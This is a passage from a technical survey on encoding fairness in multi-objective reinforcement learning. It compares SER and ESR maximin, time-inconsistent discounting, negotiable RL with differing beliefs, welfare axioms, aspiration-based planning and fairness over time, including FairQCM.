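*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2023) gives general conditions for a preference to have a Markov reward. It adds one axiom to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions on preferences between lotteries. SER with a minimum fails one of the standard axioms, independence. ESR averages a score over runs, so it satisfies all the standard axioms and must fail the added one on the original states. This is why enlarging the state makes a Markov reward possible for ESR but not for SER.

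Subramani and colleagues (2024) compare 17 ways of specifying an objective, including Markov rewards and multi-objective methods, and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise. Maximin fits this claim because it can be expressed as a single reward under ESR only with a much larger state, and under SER it needs an algorithm that handles several returns at once.

### Objectives with different discount factors

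A weighted sum does not always avoid these difficulties. The argument that it reduces to a single reward assumes that all the objectives have the same discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that when the discount factors differ, aggregating the objectives consistently requires a reward that depends on history as well as the current state and action.

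In his example, an agent with one state chooses at each step between work and play. Play earns a reward of 0.5 on one objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. Work earns a reward of 0.3 on the other, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted returns.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5/(1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3/(1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
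| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. Evaluated today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow 0.27. But tomorrow, playing will again be worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so an agent that recalculates the same way will play again. It puts off work every day and ends up with a value of 1.00, the lowest in the table.

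Pitis generalises the example to an impossibility theorem, which shows that no way of combining the objectives satisfies all of these conditions:

- Each objective's preferences, and the combined preference, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
- The preferences are dynamically consistent, so today's ranking of plans for tomorrow is the same as tomorrow's.
- If every objective is indifferent between two plans, the combined preference is indifferent too.
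- The method works for any set of individual preferences, including ones with different discount factors, and every objective can affect the result.

By Harsanyi's theorem, the conditions on lotteries and indifference force the combined value to be a weighted sum. Let the weights be w₁ and w₂. Now compare two plans that begin with the same action, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between their values from tomorrow onwards on the two objectives. Seen from today, the combined difference is

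w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.

Dynamic consistency requires this to equal tomorrow's combined difference, discounted at some overall rate Γ:

Γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

The two expressions can agree for every pair of plans only if γ₁ = γ₂ = Γ. For playing instead of working tomorrow, D₁ is 0.5 and D₂ is −0.3. The combined difference is −0.02 when evaluated today and +0.2 when evaluated tomorrow, so the agent plans today to work tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes it prefers to play.

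Pitis's remedy is to update the weights after every step. The agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor and divides it by the overall discount factor, Γ. It must store one extra number per objective. With Γ = 0.9, the weight on work stays at 1 and the weight on play falls from 1 to 0.56. Playing a second time is then worth 0.28, less than the 0.3 for working, so the agent keeps to its plan. Pitis doesn't settle how to choose Γ, which he regards as a question of values. Changing Γ doesn't affect the agent's choices in this example, because it multiplies both weights by the same number.

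Pitis describes the new reward as non-Markovian and writes that the agent must remember having played. But if the discount factors are constant, the weights depend only on how many steps have passed, so the agent only has to count steps. It needs a record of its history only if the discount factors vary with the state or action, which his general model allows.

The best policy under maximin can also depend on the time step. If the procrastinating agent maximises the lower of its two expected returns, the best memoryless policy plays with probability 0.75 and scores 0.75. Playing for ten steps and then working forever gives returns of 0.999 for play and 1.046 for work. This schedule does better because most of the value of play comes in the first few steps, while much of the value of work comes later. A randomised schedule is enough for SER when each objective has its own constant discount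 factor, because the expected returns depend only on the probability of each state-action pair at each step.

A plan that stays consistent in this way gives the first step complete control over all later ones. Pitis accepts this for an agent's short-term plans but not for decisions that affect later generations. He proposes to mix the updated weights with the starting weights:

new weight = η × (old weight × γᵢ/Γ) + (1 − η) × starting weight.

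With η = 1, the agent commits fully to its first plan, and with η = 0, it keeps no memory of that plan. With Γ = 0.9, the procrastinating agent plays once and then works forever if η is above 0.9, but it plays forever if η is 0.6 or lower. In another of Pitis's examples, the agent's preferences change over ten steps until it wants to play once every ten steps. With η = 0.95, it plays once, works for 23 steps and then plays every ten steps. Under the agent's preferences at the first step, this plan has a value of 3.163, compared with 3.200 for the plan it would have chosen by those preferences alone. The difference is small because those preferences give little weight to the distant future.

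### People with different beliefs

The best policy can also depend on history when the objectives belong to people who disagree about facts. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers a robot that divides a cake for its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Each knows the other's belief but keeps their own.

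If the robot always splits the cake, each owner gets 20. Suppose it instead gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake looks red and to Bob if it looks green. By their own beliefs, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this arrangement, which is in effect a bet on the cake's color.

No fixed weights produce the bet. If Alice's share of the total weight is above two thirds, the robot gives her the whole cake, whatever its colour. If her share is below one third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake, and if it is in between, the robot splits the cake. At exactly one third or two thirds, two choices tie, but Critch shows that breaking the tie by colour still leaves one owner expecting less than 27.

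Critch proves that any policy that neither person could improve on without loss to the other must change the weights as observations come in. After a series of observations o, the agent maximises

w₁ × P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂ × P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o].

Here wᵢ is a person's starting weight, Pᵢ(o) is the probability this person assigned to the observations, given the agent's actions, and Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o] is the utility the person would now expect. With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the weights to 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the cake then scores 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3.

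The proof uses an imaginary lottery. With probability w₁, Alice wins, which means that her beliefs about the world are true and only her utility counts. Otherwise Bob wins, and the same holds for him. The best policy for this problem maximises the weighted sum of the utilities that Alice and Bob each expect. The agent doesn't know who won, but it can learn from its observations. By Bayes' rule, seeing a red cake makes it more likely that Alice won, so the agent gives her utility more weight. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, observations give no evidence about who won, and the weights stay fixed.

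Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, present the same result and apply it to contracts, shared office software and AI systems that several countries own together. They hope such systems will make joint ownership attractive enough to prevent an arms race. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, also built a simple agent that follows the rule and studied its behaviour in a small environment.

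The agent needs to remember only one number per person, the running product of the probabilities that person gave to the observations. Small differences in these probabilities add up quickly. If Alice gives each observation a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.5, equal starting weights become about 97% for Alice and 3% for Bob after 20 observations.

The cake bet is also the maximin policy if the robot judges each owner's expected utility by that owner's own beliefs. Yet in every run one of them gets nothing, and their high expectations can't both be right. If the true probability that the cake looks red is p, Alice gets 30p on average and Bob gets 30(1 − p), so at least one of them averages 15 or less. An even split would give each of them 20. A couple who knowingly make such a bet may have no complaint, but the rule is a weak basis for a public service because it would move priority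 away from people whose forecasts turn out worse, some of whom may already be the worst off.

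## Encoding fairness in a utility function

A Markov reward scores one step at a time, so it cannot express most fairness rules. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function can score a whole run, including who received what and in which order. It gives each possible outcome a number, and the agent ranks lotteries (options whose outcomes depend on chance) by the average of those numbers. A designer can express many more fairness rules this way, but not all.

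### Which minimum is a utility function

ESR fits the definition because it averages the lowest return of each run. SER can score a coin toss between two outcomes above either outcome, which an average of utilities can't do, so it doesn't fit the definition.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference has a utility function exactly when it meets a few axioms. In the version that Pitis uses for reinforcement learning, the agent must rank all lotteries consistently, small changes in the odds must not cause sudden jumps in the ranking, and the ranking must satisfy the independence axiom. SER with a minimum meets every condition except independence.

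The independence axiom says that if p is better than q, then a lottery that gives p with probability α and otherwise r must be better than one that gives q with probability α and otherwise r, whatever r is. The reasoning is that both lotteries give the same thing if r comes up, so only the other branch should affect the choice.

### One good and two people

The best-known objection to applying this axiom to fairness comes from *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967). *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes Diamond's example, in which a government can give one indivisible good to either of two identical people, A and B. Giving it to A yields (1, 0) and giving it to B yields (0, 1), and these are equally good. Mixing each option half and half with giving the good to A produces two lotteries. The first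 gives the good to A for certain, and the second is a fair coin toss between A and B. Independence implies that the coin toss is no better than giving the good to A for certain.

Many people would disagree, because the toss gives both people a fair chance. SER maximin also ranks the toss higher, scoring it at ½ and either gift at 0. ESR maximin scores all three options at 0, since someone always ends up with nothing.

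ESR has a different cost, which appears when a gamble competes with a small certain gain.

| Option | Expected returns | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) for certain | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Equal chances of (4, 0) and (0, 4) | (2, 2) | 2 | 0 |

An ESR agent takes the certain option, although the gamble has twice the expected return on each objective. It would do so even if the certain option were only (0.01, 0.01). If the objectives belong to two people who each care only about their own expected return, both would prefer the gamble, but the agent would still take the certain option.

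### Harsanyi's theorem

These two drawbacks are connected. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that society's preferences do too. He also assumed Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. Under these assumptions, society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. Epstein and Segal note that his proof was incomplete, but others have since proved the theorem rigorously.

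The gamble between (4, 0) and (0, 4) shows why. Each person expects 2 from it, the same as from a certain (2, 2), so by Pareto indifference the gamble and (2, 2) must have the same score. If society has a utility function, the gamble's score is also the average of the scores of (4, 0) and (0, 4). A rule that treats both people alike gives those two outcomes equal scores, so each must score the same as (2, 2). The rule therefore can't prefer an even split to giving everything to one person.

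A rule that ranks the even split above either outcome of the gamble must violate independence or depart from the two people's indifference between the gamble and the even split. SER maximin preserves their indifference but violates independence, because it ranks the gamble above both of its possible outcomes. ESR maximin satisfies independence but ranks the even split above the gamble. The same trade-off applies to Nash welfare, the generalised Gini function with unequal weights and any other rule whose ranking differs from that of a weighted sum.

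The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, but Alice and Bob used different ones when they bet on the colour of their cake. Pitis suggests that a designer could justify this assumption by computing every party's expected utility from a single set of probabilities, such as the agent's own.

### Choosing before or after the uncertainty

Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, connects the choice of rule to when society chooses. He considers rules that pick one allocation of utility from each set of possible allocations. If a rule is Pareto-optimal and meets a linearity condition, it must be utilitarian. A concavity condition also leaves room for the egalitarian rule, provided that removing options the rule would not have chosen never changes its choice. (This last requirement has a similar name to the independence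 axiom but is a different condition.)

The earlier example of two jobs competing for one machine illustrates the conditions. A step on the machine earned 4 for one owner or 1 for the other, and the maximin controller divided the time so that each expected 0.8. Suppose now that each job is equally likely to be the productive one. If the controller plans after learning which job is productive, each owner expects 0.8 in either case. If it plans beforehand, it can commit to giving the machine to whichever job proves productive, and each owner expects 2. Both owners therefore gain from early planning, which is the kind of advantage the concavity condition describes. A controller that maximises the total gives the machine to the productive job whether it plans early or late, so it meets the linearity condition, which requires that timing make no difference.

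The maximin controller gets the benefit only if it keeps to its plan. Once the first job proves productive, the plan gives that job's owner 4 and the other owner nothing. A controller that started over at that point would go back to giving each owner 0.8.

### Why the agent wants to toss again

In Diamond's example, the SER agent has the same incentive to toss again after every toss, so it never hands over the good. Suppose the coin lands in A's favour. The agent can give the good to A, for a minimum of 0, or toss again, for a minimum of ½. If each toss delays the gift and the discount factor is γ, another toss is worth γ/2, which is still more than 0, so the agent still tosses again.

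A policy that the designer computes once, at the start, avoids this problem because it already specifies what to do when A has won. The problem arises for an agent that plans again during the run. That agent would have to remember that B had a chance of winning. Remembering the accrued reward doesn't help, because neither person has received anything when the coin lands.

The main dispute is whether it may do so. Economists use "consequentialism" to mean the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen. (The moral theory of the same name is separate.) An agent that follows this principle and always keeps to its plans must satisfy independence. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the principle for agents whose preferences violate independence. In his view, a risk someone has already borne is gone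 in the same sense as something they have consumed, and it can still affect what is best now.

Epstein and Segal turn this idea into a rule for social choices. Let q be the lottery that the agent would have faced had chance gone the other way, and let α be the probability of that branch. The agent now prefers r to s exactly when, before the uncertainty resolved, it would have preferred

α × q + (1 − α) × r to α × q + (1 − α) × s.

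After A wins the toss, q is the branch in which B gets the good, and α is ½. Giving the good to A makes the overall expected returns (½, ½), with a minimum of ½. Tossing again makes them (¼, ¾), with a minimum of ¼, so the agent gives the good to A.

In another of Epstein and Segal's examples, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. They score the results by the product of the two utilities, but the same conflict arises with a minimum. The best SER plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each expects 7. If person 1 wins the health, the planned division gives (12, 2), but an agent that starts afresh would give both units of money to person 2, for (10, 3). An agent that follows the updating rule keeps to the plan, because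 changing the division would change the expected utilities before the toss from (7, 7) to (6, 7.5).

An ESR agent avoids this conflict because its policy from the start is to give all the money to whoever loses the toss. The minimum is then 3 in every run, but each person's expected return is only 6.5.

### How far the case for the coin supports maximin

Epstein and Segal replace independence with two weaker conditions. If two lotteries are equally good, mixing them 30:70 must be as good as mixing them 70:30. If they are equally good and people disagree about which is better, a fair coin toss between them must be strictly better than either. With continuity and a strong Pareto condition, these imply a quadratic welfare function. One version, which treats everyone alike, is

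(average expected utility)² − κ × (variance of expected utility across people).

With two people and positive utilities, κ can be any number above 0 and up to 1. When κ = 1, the function is the product of the two utilities, known as Nash welfare.

Maximin lies outside this family. It ties (1, 5) with (2, 1), but a 3:1 mix of the two has a minimum of 1.25, while a 1:3 mix has a minimum of 1.75. It also ignores gains to anyone who isn't worst off. A designer who accepts all of Epstein and Segal's conditions therefore has a reason to apply Nash welfare or a milder rule to expected returns, but no reason to use maximin.

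Some arguments for lotteries do not require a new welfare function. Epstein and Segal quote a judge in the trial of a sailor who had helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge thought the victims should have been chosen by lot, partly to prevent "partiality and oppression". An agent that maximises expected utility can toss a coin for that reason whenever its options are tied. But if one person would benefit slightly more, the agent always gives that person the good.

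Harsanyi also objected that nature has already held a lottery, since people are born with different talents and into different circumstances. He asked why another lottery, run by officials, should be fairer. Epstein and Segal reply that if nature's lottery counts, it may be better under their rule not to hold another. However, their theory doesn't specify when the first lottery took place.

For an SER agent, the designer settles this by choosing where a run begins. In the earlier example from Cousins and colleagues, the agent can divide the later rewards evenly if the run begins before one person gets the bonus, but has to compensate the other person if it begins afterwards. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either starting point.

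### Describing outcomes more finely

John Broome proposed a way to prefer the coin toss without violating the independence axiom. "B gets nothing after a fair toss" and "B gets nothing because the government chose A" are different outcomes, and the first may be better for B. Suppose that having had a fair chance is worth 0.2 to the loser. The toss then leads to (1, 0.2) or (0.2, 1), so its ESR score is 0.2, while giving the good to A outright still scores 0. A second toss adds nothing, so the agent tosses once and gives the good to the winner.

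*Social welfare functions and fairness* takes a related approach, treating procedures for allocating goods as the objects of people's preferences. Harsanyi's theorem then still gives a weighted sum of utilities, but each person's utility can depend non-linearly on the procedure's probabilities, so the sum may avoid Diamond's objection.

The usual complaint is that this makes the axioms empty, because no preference can violate independence if a designer may split an outcome in two whenever one seems to. One reply is to allow only distinctions that someone could reasonably care about, such as whether the chance was fair, but not the colour of the coin. But the axioms then depend on a prior judgement about what is fair, which is what the utility function was meant to express. The theorem also assumes that the agent can rank every lottery over outcomes, including one that yields "A wins after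 a fair toss" with certainty, and no such lottery can exist.

Reinforcement learning adds a practical problem, because a run in which A receives the good looks the same whether the policy picks A half the time or always. To reward a fair chance, the designer has to make the toss a visible event in the environment, with known odds, and record it in the state. Pitis similarly doubts that preferences between histories should satisfy independence without further assumptions, because people often judge what happened by what might have happened instead.

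### Fleurbaey's defence of judging by outcomes

Diamond, and Epstein and Segal, judge fairness ex ante, by the chances people have before the outcome is known. Fleurbaey (2009) argues in *Assessing risky social situations* for judging it ex post, by the outcome itself. He imagines a change in climate that will either help the high latitudes and harm the low ones or do the reverse. Either way, the final distribution of well-being will be much worse than it is today. Yet if everyone's expected well-being stays the same, the change counts as harmless under a rule based only on expectations.

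SER maximin makes this mistake when choosing between (1, 1) and the gamble on (4, 0) or (0, 4). It ranks the gamble above (1, 1), although it ranks both of the gamble's possible outcomes below (1, 1). Fleurbaey asks what an all-knowing adviser with the same values would recommend. The adviser would recommend (1, 1) whichever way the gamble was going to turn out, so the agent can work out the advice without knowing the outcome.

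He answers the charge of overruling people by arguing that they agree only because they do not know how the gamble will end. If they knew, one of the two would want it and the other would not. A rule that follows their shared expectations respects their uninformed preferences but disregards the informed preference of whoever will lose. This argument is persuasive for a gamble taken once, but less so for one that the same people face every day.

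Fleurbaey does want to respect expectations when everyone shares the same fate, because a risk then creates no inequality. Suppose a rule does this, never makes the dominance mistake above, and prefers one certain outcome to another if it is better for everyone. He proves that the rule must replace each outcome with the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then average these levels over chance. For maximin, this level is the minimum, so ESR maximin has the required form.

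Other rules pass this test only in the right form. Suppose two people face a gamble in which both get 9 or both get 1, with equal probability, so each expects 5. The sum of logarithms, averaged over runs, ranks a guaranteed 4 each above the gamble, although both people would rather gamble. The average product ranks the gamble above a guaranteed 6 each, although both would rather have the 6. The average geometric mean ranks the options as the two people do in both cases. All three formulas rank guaranteed outcomes identically, and designers often treat them as interchangeable versions of Nash welfare, but under ESR they can select different policies.

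Fleurbaey also gives conditions that single out one strict version of the ex post approach. It first compares the expected value of the lowest position, which is ESR maximin, then breaks ties by the expected value of the second-lowest position, and so on, whoever occupies those positions in each outcome. Besides dominance and equal treatment of people, the conditions require the rule to respect expectations whenever people keep the same order in every outcome. They also require it to accept any narrowing of the gap between two people when one is better off than the other in every outcome, however much the better-off person loses. Replacing this last condition, which may seem too strong, with continuity leads to a family of generalised Gini rules applied to each outcome.

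### The cost of the ex post approach

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a utility of 2 for certain, and Ann can exchange hers for an equal chance of 4.2 or 0.2. The exchange raises her expected utility to 2.2 and doesn't affect Bob.

Even at 4.2, the exchange is worse under ESR maximin, because it lowers the average minimum from 2 to 1.1. If Bob had 5 instead of 2, the exchange would be better. The ranking of Ann's prospects therefore depends on Bob's level, even though the exchange doesn't affect him.

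Fleurbaey points out that in real life the people who face no risk are those who have already died. A rule of this kind would have to consider their well-being when assessing future risks. Leaving them out makes the assessment depend on when it is made. Similarly, an objective that can gain nothing more in the current run still affects an ESR agent's choices through the accrued reward.

It is tempting to add a condition that protects Ann. When some people share a risk equally and everyone else is certain of what they will get, the rule should follow the preference of those who bear the risk. But Fleurbaey proves that this condition and dominance together lead back to a weighted sum. With inequality aversion, they contradict each other:

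- Ann's equal chances of 4.2 and 0.2, with Bob at 2, must be better than 2 each for certain, because Ann expects more.
- 2 each for certain must be better than equal chances of 2.9 each and 0.9 each, because both people expect only 1.9 from that gamble.
- Yet maximin prefers the shared gamble to Ann's gamble in either outcome, since 2.9 is above 2 and 0.9 is above 0.2.

A compromise between the ex ante and ex post approaches still has these problems. *Unequal uncertainties and uncertain inequalities* (Gajdos and Maurin, 2004) gives axioms under which the value of uncertain incomes must lie strictly between their ex ante and ex post values. Fleurbaey objects that averaging an ex ante rule and an ex post rule combines the drawbacks of both. For example, the average of the SER and ESR scores is 1 for the gamble on (4, 0) or (0, 4). This average ranks the gamble below a certain 1.5 each, although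 each person expects 2 from the gamble. It also ranks the gamble above a certain 0.5 each, although both outcomes of the gamble score 0. Each fault is milder than under the corresponding pure rule, so a designer might still accept the compromise.

### Geometric rationality

Scott Garrabrant agrees with Diamond in his posts on geometric rationality and rejects the independence axiom outright. In his model, an agent has several utility functions with weights that add up to 1, and it ranks lotteries by the weighted geometric mean of their expected utilities. With equal weights, this is Nash welfare applied to expected returns, so it falls under SER. He intends the model to cover groups as well as one person's competing wishes.

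His main example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which they would accept. The following utilities fit this example.

| City | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 6 | 2 |
| Boston | 3 | 6 |
| California | 3 | 10 |

If there is no prospect of the job, Boston is the better choice under both maximin and Nash welfare. When the job is possible, the couple must plan for the 20% chance that no offer comes. Choosing Atlanta in that case gives expected utilities of (3.6, 8.4), and choosing Boston gives (3, 9.2). Both rules now favour Atlanta, because Bob does well in the more likely case. The chance of California has reversed the ranking of the other two cities, which violates independence.

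Suppose no offer comes, and the couple can pay a penny to switch from Atlanta to Boston. If they reconsidered from scratch, they would pay, even though they had turned down the same plan when it was free. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they follow the policy that looked best before the news. He calls this being updateless. This is essentially Machina's reply, but Garrabrant goes further and says that a couple who had never discussed the matter should still do what they would have agreed to beforehand.

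That demand is harder to accept than keeping an actual promise. Bob gives up Boston in return for a chance that came to nothing, under an agreement he never made. An ESR agent would compensate him for his bad luck and choose Boston. Bob might also offer Alice a trade for Boston that leaves them both better off. Garrabrant concedes that they should maximise the sum of their utilities if they could transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, but he assumes that no efficient compensation exists for a decision this large. Broome's approach could also apply here, by letting the couple's utility depend on whether the offer came, but it again risks making the axiom trivial.

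Garrabrant also shows that, given a zero point and a weight for each person, the utilities can be scaled so that the same action is best under both utilitarian and egalitarian rules, and that this action maximises Nash welfare. In the original two-job example, maximising Nash welfare means dividing the time equally, for expected returns of (2, 0.5). If the designer divides each owner's returns by these values, the equal division gives (1, 1). It is then the maximin choice, and no other division has a higher sum. This is one principled way to choose the weights inside a minimum, but the designer still has to set the zero points.

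### Targets in place of utilities

A designer can also state which results are acceptable instead of writing a utility function. In Diamond's example, requiring each person's expected return to be at least ½ rules out giving the good to either person outright but permits the coin toss. Like SER maximin, this kind of floor can't be expressed as maximising an expected utility. Skalse and Abate likewise found that floors can rarely be expressed as a Markov reward.

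Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, develop a planning method for goals of this kind. The designer specifies a convex set of acceptable expected totals, called an aspiration set. The totals need not be things that anyone wants to maximise. For example, an instruction to buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each sets the number of items and limits the cost. The agent then carries its target through the run:

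1. It gives each available action a target that is achievable after that action, and chooses action probabilities so that the targets average out within the current aspiration set.
2. It draws an action at random with those probabilities.
3. It assigns a target to each possible next state, so that the rewards for the step plus the remaining targets average out within the action's target.
4. It performs the action, sees which state follows, adopts that state's target and repeats the process.

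Every target stays achievable, so the agent meets the original target in expectation. In the two-step version of the three-action problem, the designer might start with a target of (3, 3). If the agent takes a1 and receives (3, 0), the remaining target is (0, 3), which only a2 can meet.

This procedure can also stop the agent from tossing the coin repeatedly. An agent that starts with a target of (½, ½) can switch to (1, 0) if A wins the toss and to (0, 1) if B wins. Another toss would give (½, ½), which misses the new target, so the agent gives the good to the winner. The agent doesn't need a separate record of B's chance because the target takes its place. The agent could instead keep (½, ½) in both states and toss again, but it can't do so forever, because the method applies only to environments in which a run ends and never returns to an earlier state.

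The exact set of achievable totals can have a complicated shape, so Dima and colleagues approximate it with a simplex, a generalization of a triangle to any number of dimensions. Its corners are the expected totals of a few deterministic memoryless policies. They shift and shrink the targets to fit inside these simplices. Preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, and the work at each step grows only polynomially with the number of totals. By comparison, the time needed to plan for ESR over accrued rewards grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

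Dima and colleagues avoid maximising because an agent that maximises a faulty measure may do harm. Many policies usually meet the same target, so the agent can prefer cautious actions. However, their guarantee covers only expected totals. In the luck problem, a coin toss meets a target of (4, 4), although half of the runs end at (8, 0) or (0, 8), and the target does not require balance during a run. The designer must also know the transition probabilities and choose a feasible target. Setting every floor at the highest feasible common level gives SER maximin, while a lower floor gives the agent more freedom to be cautious.

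## Keeping an allocation fair throughout a long run

An agent can give everyone equal totals by the end of every run and still keep someone waiting for most of it. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B for the next two. The other sends each country 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under both plans, so ESR with a minimum ranks them equally, even though B gets no vaccine for the first two months of the first plan.

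### When to check

Alamdari and colleagues start with a status function, which gives each person a number for how well the run has treated them so far. The accrued reward is one example. They then define four kinds of fairness, which differ in when someone looks at these numbers:

- Long-term fairness looks only at the end of the run.
- Periodic fairness looks after every p steps.
- Anytime fairness looks after every step.
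- Bounded fairness looks whenever a chosen condition holds, for example after each million doses.

Suppose an agent gives eight items to A and B, and their totals may differ by at most 1 at any check.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the item | A | B | B | A | A | A | B | B |
| Totals of A and B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 3 | 4, 4 |
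| Difference | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

This run passes the long-term test and the periodic test with p = 4. Because of step 6, it fails the anytime test and the periodic test with p = 2 or p = 3. It would pass a bounded test applied only when B has just received an item. The choice of condition can therefore hide an imbalance, even unintentionally.

### Combining the checks

If the checks produce scores instead of a pass or a fail, the designer also has to combine them. One option is to take the minimum across people at each check and add up the results. The first vaccine plan then scores 0 + 0 + 20,000 + 40,000 = 60,000, and the second scores 100,000. The first plan would score 0 under RSR, which takes the minimum of each step's rewards. Anytime fairness instead uses the totals so far, so a country that waits can still catch up.

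Alamdari and colleagues also suggest being "Rawlsian with respect to time", which means counting only the worst check. This works poorly when accrued rewards never fall, because the lowest total never falls either. The first check is then always the worst, and nothing the agent does afterwards can change the score. This problem does not arise if each check instead measures how far each country is below an equal share of the doses delivered so far. The largest shortfall is then 20,000 doses in the first plan and zero in the second.

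Multiplying the scores creates a different difficulty. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, apply the same scheme to an AI assistant that books restaurants for five friends. The status function counts how often each friend got their preferred kind of restaurant, and the score is the product of all these counts at every tenth dinner. They warn that a high score may be impossible if the checks come at every step. In this example, if the friends all prefer different kinds of restaurant, four of the counts are zero after the first dinner, so with a check after every dinner, every sequence of bookings scores zero.

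Scoring each check separately also ignores who was behind. The orders A, B, A, B and A, B, B, A have the same size of gap between A and B at every step, but in the first order only B ever falls behind. To detect this, Alamdari and colleagues propose adding up how far each person was above or below the average at every step, and penalising the squares of these sums. The first order scores −2 and the second 0. But giving three items to A, six to B and three more to A also scores 0, even though each person falls three items behind at some point.

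In all these versions, a policy's score is the average of its runs' scores, so long-term fairness with a minimum is the same as ESR.

### What each test needs to remember

For long-term fairness, the agent can use the accrued reward and the time, as under ESR. For periodic fairness, it also needs a counter that cycles from 0 to p − 1. For bounded fairness, it needs whatever information determines when the next check comes. The agent may have to remember more depending on how the checks are combined. If only the worst check counts, it may need the worst score so far, and the penalty on squares requires a running sum for each person.

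Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track a status function exactly if and only if the function has finitely many values and a finite automaton can tell which value applies. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the history one step at a time. Returns usually fail this condition in endless tasks, even with discounting, because they can take infinitely many values. In a run of limited length with whole-number rewards, the agent can store the totals.

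The anytime test above is stricter than a long-term test but can need less memory. The agent can apply it with only four memory values: A is one ahead, the two are level, B is one ahead, or the run has already failed. In a run of unknown length, a long-term test has no fixed limit on the number of values, because B might still catch up even when A is a thousand items ahead.

### FairQCM and experiences that never happened

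An agent that remembers totals has to learn what to do for each combination of state and totals, but it will rarely see most of them. FairQCM (Fair Q-Learning with Counterfactual Memories) reuses each experience to learn about several combinations.

Suppose five customers have received (3, 1, 4, 2, 2) doughnuts and the agent gives one to the second customer, making the totals (3, 2, 4, 2, 2). What happened at the counter did not depend on the totals, so the agent can calculate the new totals and reward if the same step had started from (4, 3, 5, 4, 3). It then learns from this imagined step as if it were real. The agent needs to know how its memory (here, the totals) changes and how the reward depends on it, but not the environment's transition probabilities.

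The agent must choose the imagined totals before it sees the result of its action. If it imagined extra steps only after winning a lottery, it would overestimate the chance of winning. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, with this precaution, the version that stores its values in a table converges to the optimal policy under the usual conditions for Q-learning. The proof does not cover the neural network version they use in their main experiments.

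In the first experiment, a shop bakes one doughnut at each of 100 steps. Each of five customers is at the counter with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The reward at each step is zero if the doughnut is wasted. Otherwise, it is the sum of log(total + 1) over the customers, where total is each customer's doughnut total. This reward is based on Nash welfare, not a minimum. For each real experience, FairQCM adds 32 imagined ones, covering every way of adding 1 or 2 to each customer's total.

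Some competing methods store each customer's total, each total minus the lowest one, or totals that reset to zero whenever they are all equal. Another keeps no explicit record but uses a recurrent network, which learns its own summary of the past. Over ten training runs of 1,000 episodes each, FairQCM reached higher Nash welfare than all of these. It also did best in a smaller version of the task with three customers, 12 steps and a table instead of a network.

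In the second experiment, a bank lends to two groups of two people over 40 steps. The fairness score is the negative of the difference between the number of loans each group receives, and the bank must also make a profit of at least 10%. Every method met the profit target, and FairQCM had the best fairness scores. But the score would also be perfect if both groups received the same number of loans and one person in each group got all of them. The number of loans is also a doubtful measure of benefit, because applicants in the poorer group start with a 50% chance of defaulting, and a default lowers their credit score.

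Alamdari and colleagues present the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. In the doughnut shop, FairQCM learned from 2,048 stored experiences at a time, while the agents with explicit records learned from 64, so some of its advantage may come from larger batches. The two competitors that subtract or reset the totals were also at a disadvantage because the reward depends on the level of the totals and not only on the differences. FairQCM is still attractive when real experience is scarce and computing power is plentiful. However, its imagined totals in the shop change the gap between any two customers by at most 1, so the agent learns little from them about large imbalances.

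### Forgetting the past gradually

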